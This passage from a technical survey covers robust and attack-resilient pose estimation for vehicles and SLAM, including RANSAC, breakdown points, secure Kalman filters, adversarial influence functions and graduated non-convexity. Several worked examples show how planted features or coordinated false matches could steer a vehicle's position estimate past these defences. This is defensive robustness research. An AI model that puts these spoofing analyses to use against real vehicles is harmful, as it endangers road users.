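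A planted feature that enters the map also belongs to the second group. An adversary who controls how a pattern appears during triangulation can partly control the depth that the software assigns to it. A pattern that seems to be 2 metres away when it is 20 metres away gets ten times its proper multiplier. In later frames, its residual may be small because its place in the map is wrong. Bundle adjustment also moves the map points, so the multipliers themselves become unknowns, a problem that protection against large residuals does not address.

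The front end limits the error in a single frame, which the theory does not account for. A search circle of 15 pixels, as in the ORB-SLAM family, rules out a match that is wrong by 150 pixels in one frame. For a point at 2 metres, 15 pixels correspond to a shift of 3 centimetres. But the next prediction starts from the shifted pose, so a planted feature that keeps moving could pull the estimate by 3 centimetres a frame if nothing else corrects the pose. At ten frames per second, the error would reach 0.3 metres in a second.

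### Random samples and consensus

M-estimators use all the data and reduce the weight of the suspicious part. RANSAC, which Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published in 1981, instead starts with as few data as possible. The algorithm draws a few matches at random, just enough to compute a pose, and counts how many of the other matches agree with that pose to within a set tolerance. It repeats this many times, keeps the pose with the most support, and computes the final pose by a least-squares fit to the supporting matches.

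Most samples will contain an outlier and produce nonsense, but it takes only one clean sample. If a fraction $p$ of the matches is correct and a sample has $s$ matches, then the probability that a sample is clean is about $p^s$. The number of draws $N$ that gives at least one clean sample with probability $P$ follows from $P = 1 - (1 - p^s)^N$:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - p^s)} .$$

Computing a camera pose takes at least three matches to map points, and a fourth to choose among the few solutions that three allow. To be 99% confident of drawing at least one three-match sample without outliers, RANSAC needs 11 draws if 30% of the matches are outliers, 35 at 50% and 169 at 70%. A computer can handle these quickly, but 95% outliers require about 37,000 draws, which is a lot between two camera frames. The count rises faster with larger samples. For six-point samples, Stewart gives 97 draws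 at 40% outliers and 293 at 50%. Rosen and colleagues therefore rule out RANSAC for estimating a whole SLAM trajectory, which has far too many unknowns for any sample to be both large enough to determine them and free of outliers.

Peter Rousseeuw's least median of squares, published in 1984, usually relies on the same random draws but scores each candidate differently. It minimises the median of the squared residuals,

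$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \operatorname{median}_i\ r_i(\theta)^2 .$$

Up to half of the residuals can be arbitrarily large without changing the median, so the breakdown point is 1/2, and leverage does not lower it. Unlike RANSAC, the method needs no tolerance set in advance, but it always assumes a correct majority and its estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Stewart therefore recommends a second step that estimates the scale from the median residual, keeps the points whose residuals are within about 2.5 times that scale and fits them by ordinary least squares. Because the median converges slowly, Rousseeuw proposed a variant, least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of the $h$ smallest squared residuals.

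RANSAC can succeed even when most matches are wrong. Werner cites work on aligning point clouds in which more than 95% of the matches were wrong, and experiments that went up to 99%. These results are consistent with the ceiling of one half, because that ceiling applies to the worst arrangement of the false data, and accidental mismatches are rarely coordinated. Suppose a camera has 100 matches, of which 30 are correct and 70 are false, with the false ones landing at random in an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels. The true pose fits the 30 correct matches. A pose computed from three false matches fits those three, but each other false match has only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of falling within 3 pixels of where this pose predicts it, so the false pose has far less support than the true one.

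If the adversary coordinates 31 of the 70 false matches so that they all fit one false pose, that pose has more support than the true one, which has 30 matches, and RANSAC returns it. The adversary needs only 31% of the matches because the accidental mismatches support neither pose. Additional draws make RANSAC more likely to find the pose with the most support, which here is the false pose.

Every method that looks for agreement makes the same assumption, that false matches will disagree with one another. The Hough transform, an older technique from computer vision, divides the space of possible answers into bins, lets each data point vote for the bins that fit it, and picks the bin with the most votes. Rosen and colleagues describe two newer methods for SLAM that test whether measurements are consistent with one another. One adds measurements in small batches and discards any batch that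 causes a contradiction. The other links every pair of consistent measurements in a graph and keeps the largest group in which all are linked. All three methods treat agreement with other matches as evidence that a match is correct. Repeated windows on a façade can produce false matches that agree, so the assumption can fail even without an attacker.

Tzoumas and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the smallest set of measurements to reject. This remains true if the algorithm knows the number of outliers and may reject more measurements than necessary. They conclude that one can hope for a good solution from an efficient algorithm only if nature, which picks the outliers, "is not adversarial".

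## Breakdown points and secure filters for vehicle state estimation, 2009 to 2017

The hardness result of Tzoumas and colleagues covers measurements of every kind. An engineer who knows how one vehicle's measurements depend on its position can sometimes do better, and calculate in advance how many false measurements the estimate will withstand. At a control conference in 2009, Sharon, Wright and Ma, in *Minimum Sum of Distances Estimator*, showed how to do this. Their model is

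$$y = Ax + z + e .$$

The state $x$ has $n$ unknown numbers, and $y$ holds $m$ measurements. Row $a_i$ of the matrix $A$ gives the multipliers that link measurement $i$ to the state. All measurements carry small noise $z$. The error vector $e$ is zero except in a few places, where it can take any value. The estimator minimises the sum of the absolute residuals:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_i \lvert y_i - a_i^\top x \rvert .$$

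When every measurement gives a single unknown directly, the estimate that minimises the sum of absolute errors is the median of the measurements. The sum is convex, so it has no false local minima, and linear programming software minimises it quickly.

### When the estimate fails

Suppose first that there is no noise. At the true state, every clean measurement has a residual of zero. If the candidate state moves a small distance $t$ in some direction $v$, the residual of clean measurement $i$ grows by $t\,\lvert a_i^\top v\rvert$. The adversary can choose the false values so that the same move shrinks each false residual by $t\,\lvert a_i^\top v\rvert$. The true state therefore stops being the only best answer as soon as, for some direction $v$,

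$$\sum_{i\ \text{false}} \lvert a_i^\top v\rvert \;\ge\; \sum_{i\ \text{clean}} \lvert a_i^\top v\rvert .$$

The quantity $\lvert a_i^\top v\rvert$ is the sensitivity of measurement $i$ to a move in direction $v$. The estimator fails when false measurements account for at least half of the total sensitivity in some direction, and its breakdown point is the smallest number of measurements that can reach that share. This extends the comparison of multipliers from the single sideways shift to every direction in which the state can change.

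Noise does not alter the condition. With noise, a clean residual grows by at least $t\,\lvert a_i^\top v\rvert - 2\lvert z_i\rvert$, while a false one still cannot shrink by more than $t\,\lvert a_i^\top v\rvert$. Let $S_c$ and $S_f$ be the total sensitivities of the clean and false measurements in the direction $v$, with $v$ of length one. The sum of absolute residuals is then higher than at the true state once

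$$t\,(S_c - S_f) > 2\sum_{i\ \text{clean}} \lvert z_i\rvert .$$

The estimate's error is bounded as long as $S_c$ exceeds $S_f$ in every direction. More noise raises the bound but cannot reverse the sign of $S_c - S_f$, which depends only on $A$ and on which measurements are false.

Statisticians already knew much of this. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, proved that the condition gives the exact breakdown point whatever the data are, and they built on work from 1990 and 1992. As Flores and Briceño-Arias (2013), in *Regularization of ℓ1 minimization for dealing with outliers and noise in statistics*, recount, researchers in compressed sensing later rediscovered it. Sharon and colleagues contributed a faster way to compute the breakdown point and a simple error bound for any number of false measurements below it:

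$$\lVert \hat{x} - x_0\rVert_2 \;\le\; \Big(\max_{J}\ \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}(A_J)}\Big)\,\lVert z\rVert_2 .$$

Here $x_0$ is the true state. The proof uses the set $J$ of clean measurements that the estimate $\hat{x}$ fits exactly. The noise in these measurements must equal $A_J(\hat{x}-x_0)$. The smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}(A_J)$ is the smallest change in these measurements that a unit change in the state can produce. The maximum is over all sets $J$ that the adversary could force, and below the breakdown point $\sigma_{\min}(A_J)$ is positive for every such set.

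### Eight features, two of them false

Suppose a vehicle has eight matched features. Five respond only to its forward position and three only to its sideways position, all with a multiplier of one. The estimator reduces to a median of five values for the forward position and a median of three for the sideways position. An adversary needs three false features to break the forward estimate but only two to break the sideways one, so the breakdown point is two out of eight. The median of eight direct measurements of a single quantity would fail only if four were false.

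Suppose the vehicle is at zero in both directions and the two planted features indicate a position 2 metres to the side. The estimate moves 2 metres sideways and remains correct in the forward direction. It fits seven of the eight features, the five forward ones and the two planted ones, while the true position fits only six. RANSAC would therefore choose the false position too, and software that monitors the share of inliers would measure 88% and raise no alarm.

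A different estimator would not help, because Mizera and Müller give a ceiling on the breakdown point of every regression-equivariant estimator. An estimator is regression-equivariant if its estimate shifts by exactly $\beta$ when the measurements change as they would if the true state had shifted by $\beta$. For $N$ measurements, at most $N_0$ of which are unaffected by a change of state in any single direction, the ceiling is $(N - N_0 + 1)/2$ measurements, rounded down. Here $N = 8$ and $N_0 = 5$, so the ceiling is $(8-5+1)/2 = 2$.

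The breakdown point depends on the least constrained direction. Ten more features that respond only to forward position would leave it at two, while two more that respond to sideways position would raise it to three. On a straight motorway, the least constrained direction is probably forward, because lane markings fix the sideways position all along the road, while only occasional signs or gantries fix the forward position.

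Even below the breakdown point, the estimate can be too inaccurate for a car. Suppose one sideways feature is false and the noise is at most 5 centimetres per feature. Sharon and colleagues' bound on the error is then $0.05\sqrt{8} \approx 0.14$ metres, more than the 10-centimetre tolerance. The true worst case is about 0.07 metres, because each median stays within the range of its clean values. Flores and Briceño-Arias derive another bound, proportional to $1/(2c-1)$, where $c$ is the smallest share of the sensitivity that the clean measurements keep in any direction. In the example, $1/(2c-1)$ is 1 with no false features and 3 with one. With two, $c$ is 1/3 and no bound exists.

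### Computing the breakdown point for a vehicle

The failure condition covers infinitely many directions, but Sharon and colleagues proved that it is enough to test those in which some $n-1$ independent measurements have zero sensitivity. For each set of $n-1$ rows, their algorithm finds the direction perpendicular to them and computes the sensitivity of every measurement in that direction. It then adds up the sensitivities, starting with the largest, and counts how many it takes to reach half the total. The lowest count over all the sets is the breakdown point.

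With 40 measurements and four unknowns, the new algorithm processes 9,880 sets, each requiring only a small linear system, a multiplication and a sort. The earlier method solved a linear programme for every possible pattern of error signs, or about 22.6 million programmes if the breakdown point is five. The new algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of measurements if the number of unknowns is fixed, but exponentially if both increase together.

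In a small test, they fitted a line to 40 points, for which the breakdown point is 10. With the nine leftmost points corrupted, the estimator still found a good line. Iterative trimming, which fits by least squares, discards the points with the largest residuals and fits again, failed because the corrupted points had already pulled the first fit towards themselves. According to Mizera and Müller, 10 out of 40 is the highest breakdown point this estimator can reach for a line. They show that the Cauchy loss reaches the general ceiling, 20 in this case, if the adversary cannot alter the multipliers and the software finds the global minimum. They also warn that when the software estimates the scale along with the fit, changing one data point can send a merely local solution to infinity.

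The vehicle test, described in the paper as a "real-life" application, is a simulation. Vehicle state is usually estimated with a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from a motion model and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, weighting the two by their assumed uncertainties. The filter is a form of least squares, so a single false measurement can shift the estimate by any amount.

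The simulated car averaged 85 km/h and received a position reading every second, with 10 metres of noise. Inertial sensors measured its speed and rate of turn between readings. False readings were up to 400 metres off. At each step, a run of them had a 6% chance of starting or, if already under way, a 50% chance of stopping, so about one reading in nine was false. The estimator used the latest 20 readings, or 40 coordinates, to correct four quantities: two position coordinates, heading and speed.

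| Position error | Minimum sum of distances | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9 m | 30 m |
| Maximum | 55 m | 157 m |

The Kalman filter ran with an assumed measurement noise of 200 metres to allow for the false readings. Sharon and colleagues did not compare their estimator with a Kalman filter that rejects outliers, which a careful engineer would have used. The estimator's advantage over such a filter is probably smaller than the advantage shown in the table.

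The computed breakdown point varied between four and six with the car's manoeuvres. A hand calculation gives a consistent result for a straight road at constant speed, where the problem splits into two line fits of 20 points each, one for forward position and speed and one for sideways position and heading. Each fit has a breakdown point of five. In the simulation, the number of false measurements sometimes exceeded the breakdown point, but the estimates stayed good because random errors seldom fall into the worst arrangement. An adversary could choose that arrangement, which on the straight road includes the five most recent readings and so takes five seconds of spoofing.

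### Filters that weigh each measurement

In *Map-Based Localization Under Adversarial Attacks*, Yang and Huang (2017) of the University of Delaware made the extended Kalman filter (EKF) more resistant to attacks. The EKF handles nonlinear models by linearising them around the current estimate. Their robot has no satellite positioning and measures the distance and direction to landmarks on a trusted map. Yang and Huang assume that the noise is Gaussian, that attacks can be of any size, and that the adversary may attack different sensors at each time step.

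Two of their filters use the maximum correntropy criterion (MCC). Correntropy measures the similarity of two random variables by the average of a Gaussian kernel of their difference,

$$G(r) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2b^2}\right),$$

where $b$ is the bandwidth. Maximising it amounts to minimising $1 - G(r)$, a bounded, redescending loss similar to Geman-McClure.

The basic MCC-EKF, which other researchers had developed, computes a single kernel value $d$ from all the residuals of a time step and divides the assumed noise covariance by it. If the bandwidth is two standard deviations and one sensor is off by ten, $d$ is at most $e^{-12.5}$, and the filter multiplies the noise variance of every sensor by at least about 270,000. It then gives almost no weight to any sensor, including the accurate ones, and relies on its motion prediction. Yang and Huang prove that this always happens as an attack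 grows without limit, and call this behaviour too conservative.

Their weighted version, the WMCC-EKF, gives each measurement its own kernel value, with a bandwidth between 1.4 and 2.8 standard deviations. With a bandwidth of two standard deviations, a measurement with a residual of three standard deviations keeps a weight of 0.32, and one with a residual of six keeps 0.01. A false measurement shifts the estimate most when its residual equals the bandwidth, so moderate errors do the most harm here as well.

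Yang and Huang also prove that weights can be chosen to keep the effect of an unlimited attack on a single update below any given size, with a probability above 99.7%. This guarantee is weak, since a filter that discards every measurement also satisfies it, and it does not cover errors that add up over many updates. Stronger results exist for simpler problems. *Robustness of Maximum Correntropy Estimation Against Large Outliers* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2017) derives an error bound for a single unknown that holds even when both the measurement and its multiplier contain arbitrarily large outliers. For linear regression with several unknowns, *Robustness analysis of a Maximum Correntropy framework for linear regression* (Bako, 2017) gives a condition that guarantees a bounded error. Neither result covers a filter that carries its estimate from one step to the next.

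*Attack Resilient State Estimation for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Bezzo, Weimer and colleagues, 2014) had already described a filter that inflates the assumed noise of suspect sensors. The filter estimates speed for the cruise control of two unmanned ground vehicles, using wheel encoders, inertial sensors and satellite positioning. It adds to a sensor's assumed variance whenever the sensor's residual is larger than expected, and carries the addition over to the next step. It therefore keeps giving less weight to a sensor that has been wrong for some time, whereas the weights of the WMCC-EKF depend only on the current residuals.

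### Detecting the attacked sensors first

The third filter in the Delaware report, the secure estimation EKF (SE-EKF), is designed to identify and exclude false measurements. It builds on work that treats attacks like transmission errors in a coded message. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, established the limit for a linear system without noise. Software can correct any attack on $q$ sensors if and only if every difference between two states shows up in more than $2q$ sensors over the time window. If a difference shows up in only $2q$ sensors, the adversary can falsify half of them, and the data then fit both states equally well. In the eight-feature example, a sideways difference shows up in three features, so software can correct one false feature but not two.

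Fawzi and colleagues assumed that the adversary holds the same sensors throughout, because taking over a sensor takes time and an attacker has little reason to give one up. Hu, Chang and Tomlin (2016), in *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks*, let the set change at every step. They stack the measurements of a time window into one vector,

$$Y = \Phi\,x(0) + E,$$

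where $\Phi$ combines the motion and measurement models, and $E$ holds the attacks. Multiplying by a matrix $Q^\top$ for which $Q^\top\Phi = 0$ removes the unknown state and leaves $Q^\top Y = Q^\top E$. Many attack vectors satisfy this equation, and the software picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few non-zero entries. As Sharon and colleagues note, without noise this is the same problem as minimising the sum of absolute residuals.

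With $p$ sensors, the method corrects at most $\lceil p/2 - 1\rceil$ attacks per step, which is one for four sensors and two for five, but on a particular vehicle it may correct fewer. When Hu and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with five measurements and a standard controller, the estimator could correct no attacks, because two of the quadrotor's ten modes of motion each appeared in only one measurement. Small changes to the controller made every mode visible in all five measurements, and the estimator then reached the maximum of two.

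The SE-EKF applies this method to nonlinear models. It collects measurements over a window of several time steps, linearises them and solves for a sparse attack vector. Since noise and linearisation errors leave small non-zero entries throughout this vector, the filter treats an entry as an attack only above a threshold of three to six standard deviations. It then updates the pose with the remaining measurements, including any false ones whose entries fall below the threshold, and starts a new window.

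### What the tests show

In the main simulation, a robot with two distance sensors and two direction sensors drove in a circle 5 metres across among 120 landmarks. During the attacked time steps, one, two or three randomly chosen sensors gave false readings, off by 1 metre for distance or 0.5 radians for direction. With one sensor under attack, the ordinary EKF failed and the basic MCC-EKF was much less accurate than the two new filters. Over 50 runs, the SE-EKF worked with one attacked sensor but not with two or three, as the theory predicts, while the WMCC-EKF still performed well with three.

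That result is compatible with the limit of Fawzi and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions. Their limit assumes that the software has no information about the initial state and faces the worst possible attack. The WMCC-EKF starts from a good estimate and compares each measurement with its motion prediction. The simulated attacks were large and random and did not affect half to two-thirds of the time steps, so the prediction stayed accurate enough to expose them. Yang and Huang proved that the pose remains observable if one type of measurement is clean and the robot sees at least two landmarks. Their proof shows that the clean data are enough to determine the pose, but not that a filter can identify which data are clean.

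Yang and Huang also tried an EKF with a Mahalanobis test, a common safeguard that rejects measurements whose residuals are too large for the filter's predicted uncertainty. With one sensor under attack, the WMCC-EKF was only slightly more accurate than this filter. Its uncertainty estimate was better, with an average normalised squared error of 2.97 against 4.16 (the ideal is 3 for a pose of three numbers). Most of the WMCC-EKF's gain over the ordinary EKF therefore comes from rejecting outliers, which the Mahalanobis test also does, rather than from the correntropy weights.

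The test on real driving data used the Victoria Park dataset, in which a car records its wheel odometry and the distance and direction to trees. At each step, the attack had a 20% probability of adding false values of up to 15 metres and 0.5 radians. The ordinary EKF lost the trajectory, while both new filters stayed close to it. The reference trajectory and map came from optimising the same dataset before the attacks were added, so the test does not measure accuracy against an independent source.

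In *MCC-EKF for Autonomous Car Security* (2020), Singandhupe and La used the basic correntropy filter to combine motion estimates from lidar and a stereo camera. On a simulated drive, they injected false values into the lidar software's output, leaving attacks on the raw sensor data to future work. The RMSE under attack was 3.62 with an ordinary EKF and 0.42 with the correntropy filter, the same as without an attack.

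### From these systems to a camera

None of these tests attacked camera images, and cameras differ from the systems tested. The projection of a point into an image is nonlinear, so the matrix $A$ consists of derivatives that are accurate only near one pose. A breakdown point computed from them can show whether a set of false matches can start moving the estimate, but not how far it will move. The calculation is also too slow to repeat for every frame. Two hundred matches give 400 image coordinates, and with six unknowns the algorithm would have to try about 83 billion sets of rows. The advice to count the features that constrain each direction of movement still applies, since one direction may depend on only three features even when the total is high.

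The results also assume that the adversary cannot change $A$, which is reasonable for false matches to a protected map but not for planted features that enter a SLAM map with a false depth. If the adversary can change $A$, as Mizera and Müller note, minimising the sum of absolute residuals has the same breakdown point as least squares, one measurement out of $N$.

The secure filters are designed for a limited number of attacked sensors, on the assumption that attacking one does not give the adversary control of the others. Image features are not independent in this way, because one poster can carry dozens of planted features, and an adversary who controls the image controls every measurement from that camera. Sparse attacks are therefore a more plausible assumption for a vehicle with several separate sensors than for the features in one image.

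A planted feature can also stay in view for all 20 frames of a window. It then contributes 20 sets of false measurements, so a longer window does not dilute it. Suppose that, on some stretch of road, only planted features constrain the sideways position, their assumed noise is 5 centimetres, and the filter normally corrects a tenth of any discrepancy. An adversary keeps moving the features so that they indicate a position 10 centimetres to the side of the vehicle's estimated position. At a bandwidth of two standard deviations, the WMCC-EKF gives them a weight of 0.61 and moves the estimate by about 0.6 centimetres per frame. At ten frames per second, the error passes 10 centimetres in less than two seconds. The SE-EKF's threshold would not catch a discrepancy of two standard deviations either.

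Detecting such an error requires keeping track of past measurements. *Secure Pose Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles under Cyber Attacks* adds a cumulative sum detector to an EKF that combines satellite positioning, lidar and inertial data. This kind of detector sums the discrepancies between prediction and measurement over time, after subtracting an allowance for normal noise, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Small errors in the same direction eventually trigger the alarm, unless the adversary knows the allowance and keeps the discrepancies below it.

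## Guarantees when an adversary chooses the errors, 2018 to 2026

The breakdown point measures an estimator's resistance to an adversary who changes a few measurements by any amount. An adversary who controls the camera image can instead move every feature by a fraction of a pixel. Since 2018, researchers have worked out guarantees against both, but an estimator that resists one well may be much less resistant to the other.

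### Small changes to every measurement

To measure the second kind of attack, Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, define an adversarial influence function. Their adversary sees all $N$ measurements and may change each of them, within a limit $\eta$ on the average size of the changes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert \Delta x_i\rvert^p \le \eta^p .$$

With $p = 2$, $\eta$ is the root mean square of the changes. As $p$ approaches zero, the limit turns into a cap on the number of changed measurements, which is the classical setting. The adversarial influence function (AIF) is the largest shift in the estimate per unit of $\eta$, for very small $\eta$:

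$$\mathrm{AIF}(T, x, p) = \lim_{\eta \to 0}\ \frac{1}{\eta}\,\max_{\Delta x}\ \lvert T(x + \Delta x) - T(x)\rvert .$$

For the mean, the shift is the average of the changes, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta x_i$. An average is never larger than the root mean square, so the shift is at most $\eta$. It reaches $\eta$ when the adversary moves every measurement by $\eta$ in the same direction, so the AIF is 1. Although the mean has the worst possible breakdown point, no M-estimator of location can do better against this adversary, because its estimate also moves by $\eta$ when all the data do.

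For a robust loss, differentiating the condition $\sum_i \psi(x_i - T) = 0$ gives the effect of a single measurement:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\psi'(x_i - T)}{\sum_j \psi'(x_j - T)} .$$

Under Huber's loss, $\psi'$ is 1 for measurements within the threshold and 0 for the others. If a fraction $\beta$ lies within the threshold, the adversary applies the whole allowance to that fraction. This can move each of those measurements, and so the estimate, by $\eta/\sqrt{\beta}$, which makes the AIF for $p = 2$ equal to $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. In the lane example, with seven genuine features near 0 and three planted ones at 2.0 metres, $\beta$ is 0.7 and the AIF is 1.2. Huber's loss reduced the error caused by the planted features from 0.60 to 0.086 metres, but a further change of 5 centimetres across the features can move the estimate by 6 centimetres, compared with 5 for the mean.

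The next table gives the results of Lai and Bayraktar's formulas for a large sample with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The last column is the largest value of the classical influence function. A value of 1.64σ means that if outliers make up 1% of the sample and are in the worst place, they shift the estimate by about 0.016σ.

| Estimator | Adversarial influence function, p = 2 | Largest influence of outliers |
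|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | Unlimited |
| Huber, threshold 1.35σ | 1.10 | 1.64σ |
| Huber, threshold 0.5σ | 1.62 | 1.31σ |
| Median | Unlimited | 1.25σ |

Lai and Bayraktar prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for monotone M-estimators when the noise has no upper limit. Only a $\psi$ with constant slope reaches an AIF of 1, and such a $\psi$ gives outliers unlimited influence. They also derive the best compromise, the $\psi$ with the smallest AIF for a given cap on the influence of outliers. This $\psi$ rises where data are dense and levels off in the tails. In their example with exponential noise, a loose cap of 3 raises the AIF by less than 1%, according to a calculation from their formulas. As the table shows, the AIF rises steeply only when the cap nears its minimum.

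A redescending loss carries an extra risk because its $\psi'$ is negative at large residuals, which reduces the sum in the denominator. When that sum is close to zero, a tiny change can make the estimate jump from one local minimum to another.

The median is less vulnerable than its entry suggests, because the adversarial influence function (AIF) describes only vanishingly small changes, as Lai and Bayraktar acknowledge. The adversary would concentrate on changing the middle value, but that value stops determining the median once it moves past a neighbouring value.

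Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, extend the definition to several unknowns, which pose estimation requires. For least squares and $p = 2$, their formula implies that an efficient adversary moves the features exactly as a small camera movement would, because least squares ignores any part of a disturbance that no camera movement could have produced. The estimated pose shifts by that small movement, and the residuals do not change.

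How far the pose then moves depends on the geometry. In the earlier calculation with points at 20 and 25 metres, a one-pixel error in the measured difference changed the sideways shift by 10 centimetres. An adversary can produce that error by moving the two features half a pixel each, one to the left and one to the right. A different loss would not help, so protection has to come from better geometry or from a sensor the adversary does not control.

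These results start from the feature positions from the front end. A slight change in pixel brightness can make a feature disappear or match a different map point, which is a large change in one measurement. A low AIF in the back end therefore does not limit the effect of a small change to the image.

### Why the false matches are hard to find

Against the other adversary, who corrupts some matches completely, the obvious defence is to find those matches and discard them. There are two common ways to state that task. Tzoumas and colleagues reject as few measurements as possible, on the condition that the remaining squared residuals add up to less than a set limit. Truncated least squares, which Antonante and colleagues treat alongside it, puts a price on each rejection instead:

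$$\min_{T} \sum_i \min\big(r_i(T)^2,\ \varepsilon^2\big).$$

A match that fits costs its squared residual, and a rejected match costs $\varepsilon^2$.

Rejecting as few measurements as possible can give a less accurate estimate than truncated least squares. In an example by Antonante and colleagues, the true value is 0, two correct measurements give 0, and a false one gives 4, in units of the noise's standard deviation. Both methods use limits that correct data would meet 99% of the time. The first method accepts all three measurements and returns 4/3, because the squared residuals add up to 10.67, which is below its limit of 11.35. Truncated least squares, with $\varepsilon = 2.58$, rejects the false measurement because the penalty for doing so is only 6.66, and it returns 0.

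The hardness result described earlier covers the first task, and Antonante and colleagues extend it to the second. An approximate solution may reject up to $\lambda$ times as many measurements as the best one, and may leave a residual error that is larger by up to $q$. For $m$ measurements and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there are cases in which no quasi-polynomial algorithm achieves

$$\lambda = 2^{\Omega(\log^{1-\delta} m)}$$

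together with a certain $q$ that grows polynomially with $m$. Quasi-polynomial algorithms run in time $2^{(\log m)^c}$ for some constant $c$, which covers everything polynomial and some slower methods too. Since $\lambda$ grows faster than any power of $\log m$, no such algorithm can guarantee a constant factor. The result holds even if the correct measurements contain no noise at all.

The proof assumes that randomised quasi-polynomial algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists widely believe it.

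The theorem shows that hard cases exist, but not that a vehicle will meet them. It also places no limit on the number of unknowns. In SLAM that number grows with the length of the drive, while a single camera pose has only six. A hundred matches contain 161,700 sets of three, and a computer can calculate the pose from each set and count how many matches agree with it. This is too slow to do between two frames, but the computation does not grow as explosively as in the cases the theorem describes. The hardness result is therefore a more serious obstacle for loop closure over a whole map than for one frame.

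Tzoumas and colleagues also give a bound on how far an algorithm's solution is from the best possible one. Software can compute this bound for each case after any algorithm has run, including RANSAC. A small bound shows that the case was not one of the hard ones.

### Trimming and graduated non-convexity

The simplest practical method is greedy trimming, which discards one measurement at a time until the rest agree well enough. It cannot restore a measurement it wrongly discarded.

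Adaptive trimming (ADAPT), by Tzoumas and colleagues, corrects this. After the first fit, it sets a threshold at 99% of the largest residual. It then checks every measurement against the threshold, including those it rejected earlier, and fits the ones that pass. It sets the next threshold at 99% of the largest residual among these accepted measurements. ADAPT stops once the accepted measurements fit within the noise limit and their total error has hardly changed for three rounds.

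Graduated non-convexity (GNC) approaches truncated least squares through a series of easier problems. It gives each match a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\sum_i \left[ w_i\, r_i(T)^2 + \frac{\mu(1-w_i)}{\mu + w_i}\,\varepsilon^2 \right].$$

For $\mu$ near zero, the loss is convex in the residuals. As $\mu$ grows, it turns into the truncated loss. Antonante and colleagues describe the following steps:

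1. Fit all matches with equal weights by least squares, and set $\mu$ to a small value that depends on the largest residual.
2. Keep the pose fixed and update the weights. A match gets weight 1 if its residual is below $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mu/(\mu+1)}$ and weight 0 if it is above $\varepsilon\sqrt{(\mu+1)/\mu}$. In between, the weight is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mu(\mu+1)}/r_i - \mu$.
3. Keep the weights fixed and fit the pose by weighted least squares.
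4. Multiply $\mu$ by 1.4 and return to step 2, until every weight is 0 or 1.

In the lane example with three planted features at 2.0 metres and $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 metres, GNC's successive estimates are 0.60, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.01 metres, and it settles at 0. The planted features already have no weight in the second update. Tukey's loss also reaches 0 from a good starting point, but GNC does not need one. With six planted features and four genuine ones, GNC ends at 2.0 metres, where the truncated loss is lower than at 0.

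Antonante and colleagues tested these methods on three tasks: mesh registration, which aligns measured points with a 3D model; shape alignment, which finds a car's pose from points in one image; and pose graph optimisation, which reconstructs a whole drive from measured movements and loop closures. The table gives the highest share of outliers that each method withstood. A range means that the two versions of a method gave different results. One version limits the largest residual, and the other limits the sum of squared residuals.

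| Task | Greedy | ADAPT | GNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh registration | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shape alignment | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pose graph, two dimensions | 10–60% | 80% | 90% |
| Pose graph, three dimensions | 40–60% | 40–60% | 90% |

Tzoumas and colleagues had earlier reported a limit of 90% for ADAPT in aligning 3D point clouds, but only 50% in two-view geometry, where the software computes the camera's movement between two images. Two-view geometry is the closest of these tasks to visual odometry.

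RANSAC began to fail at 30% outliers in mesh registration, but it was limited to 400 draws, and each sample needed 12 correct matches. At 40% outliers, the chance that at least one of the 400 samples contains only correct matches is about 58%. In shape alignment, where a sample needs four matches, RANSAC also tolerated 80% outliers. GNC's advantage there was speed, since its running time stayed constant while RANSAC's grew with the share of outliers.

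Both methods require the size of the noise as an input, but Antonante and colleagues also built versions that don't. The GNC version starts with a large $\varepsilon$ and reduces it until the accepted residuals look like Gaussian noise. It withstood 80% outliers in two dimensions and 90% in three. On real data from a parking garage, whose stated noise levels were unreliable, it was more accurate than ordinary GNC.

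All the outliers in these tests were random. In the pose graph tests, only loop closures were false, and the software treated the odometry as reliable and used it as the starting point. The results are therefore little evidence of how the methods would perform against an adversary. Antonante and colleagues give an example in which a single outlier leads ADAPT to the wrong solution, and leverage makes such cases easy to construct.

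In the stationary-vehicle example from the discussion of leverage, nine genuine points are 20 metres away, and one planted point appears to be 2 metres away and moves by 150 pixels. The first least-squares fit gives a shift of 0.275 metres, leaving residuals of 13.8 pixels for the genuine points and only 12.4 for the planted one. ADAPT sets its threshold at 13.6 pixels and discards all nine genuine points at once. GNC, with $\varepsilon$ at 2.58 pixels, gives the planted point more weight than any genuine point from the first update and has rejected every genuine point by the third. Both return a shift of 0.3 metres, although the vehicle is stationary. One false match in ten makes both methods fail, even though they withstood 80% or 90% random outliers, because they start with a least-squares fit that leverage corrupts.

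As with Tukey's loss earlier, the true position has the lower truncated loss here. GNC did not find the minimum, and its output does not show that it failed.

### What a certificate proves

Certifiable estimation closes this gap by returning an estimate with a proof that no other estimate has a lower loss. The proof comes from a convex problem that is easier to solve than the original.

For one unknown $x$ and measurements $y_i$, truncated least squares chooses $x$ and a weight $w_i$ of 0 or 1 for each measurement, and minimises

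$$\sum_i \left[ w_i (y_i - x)^2 + (1 - w_i)\,\varepsilon^2 \right].$$

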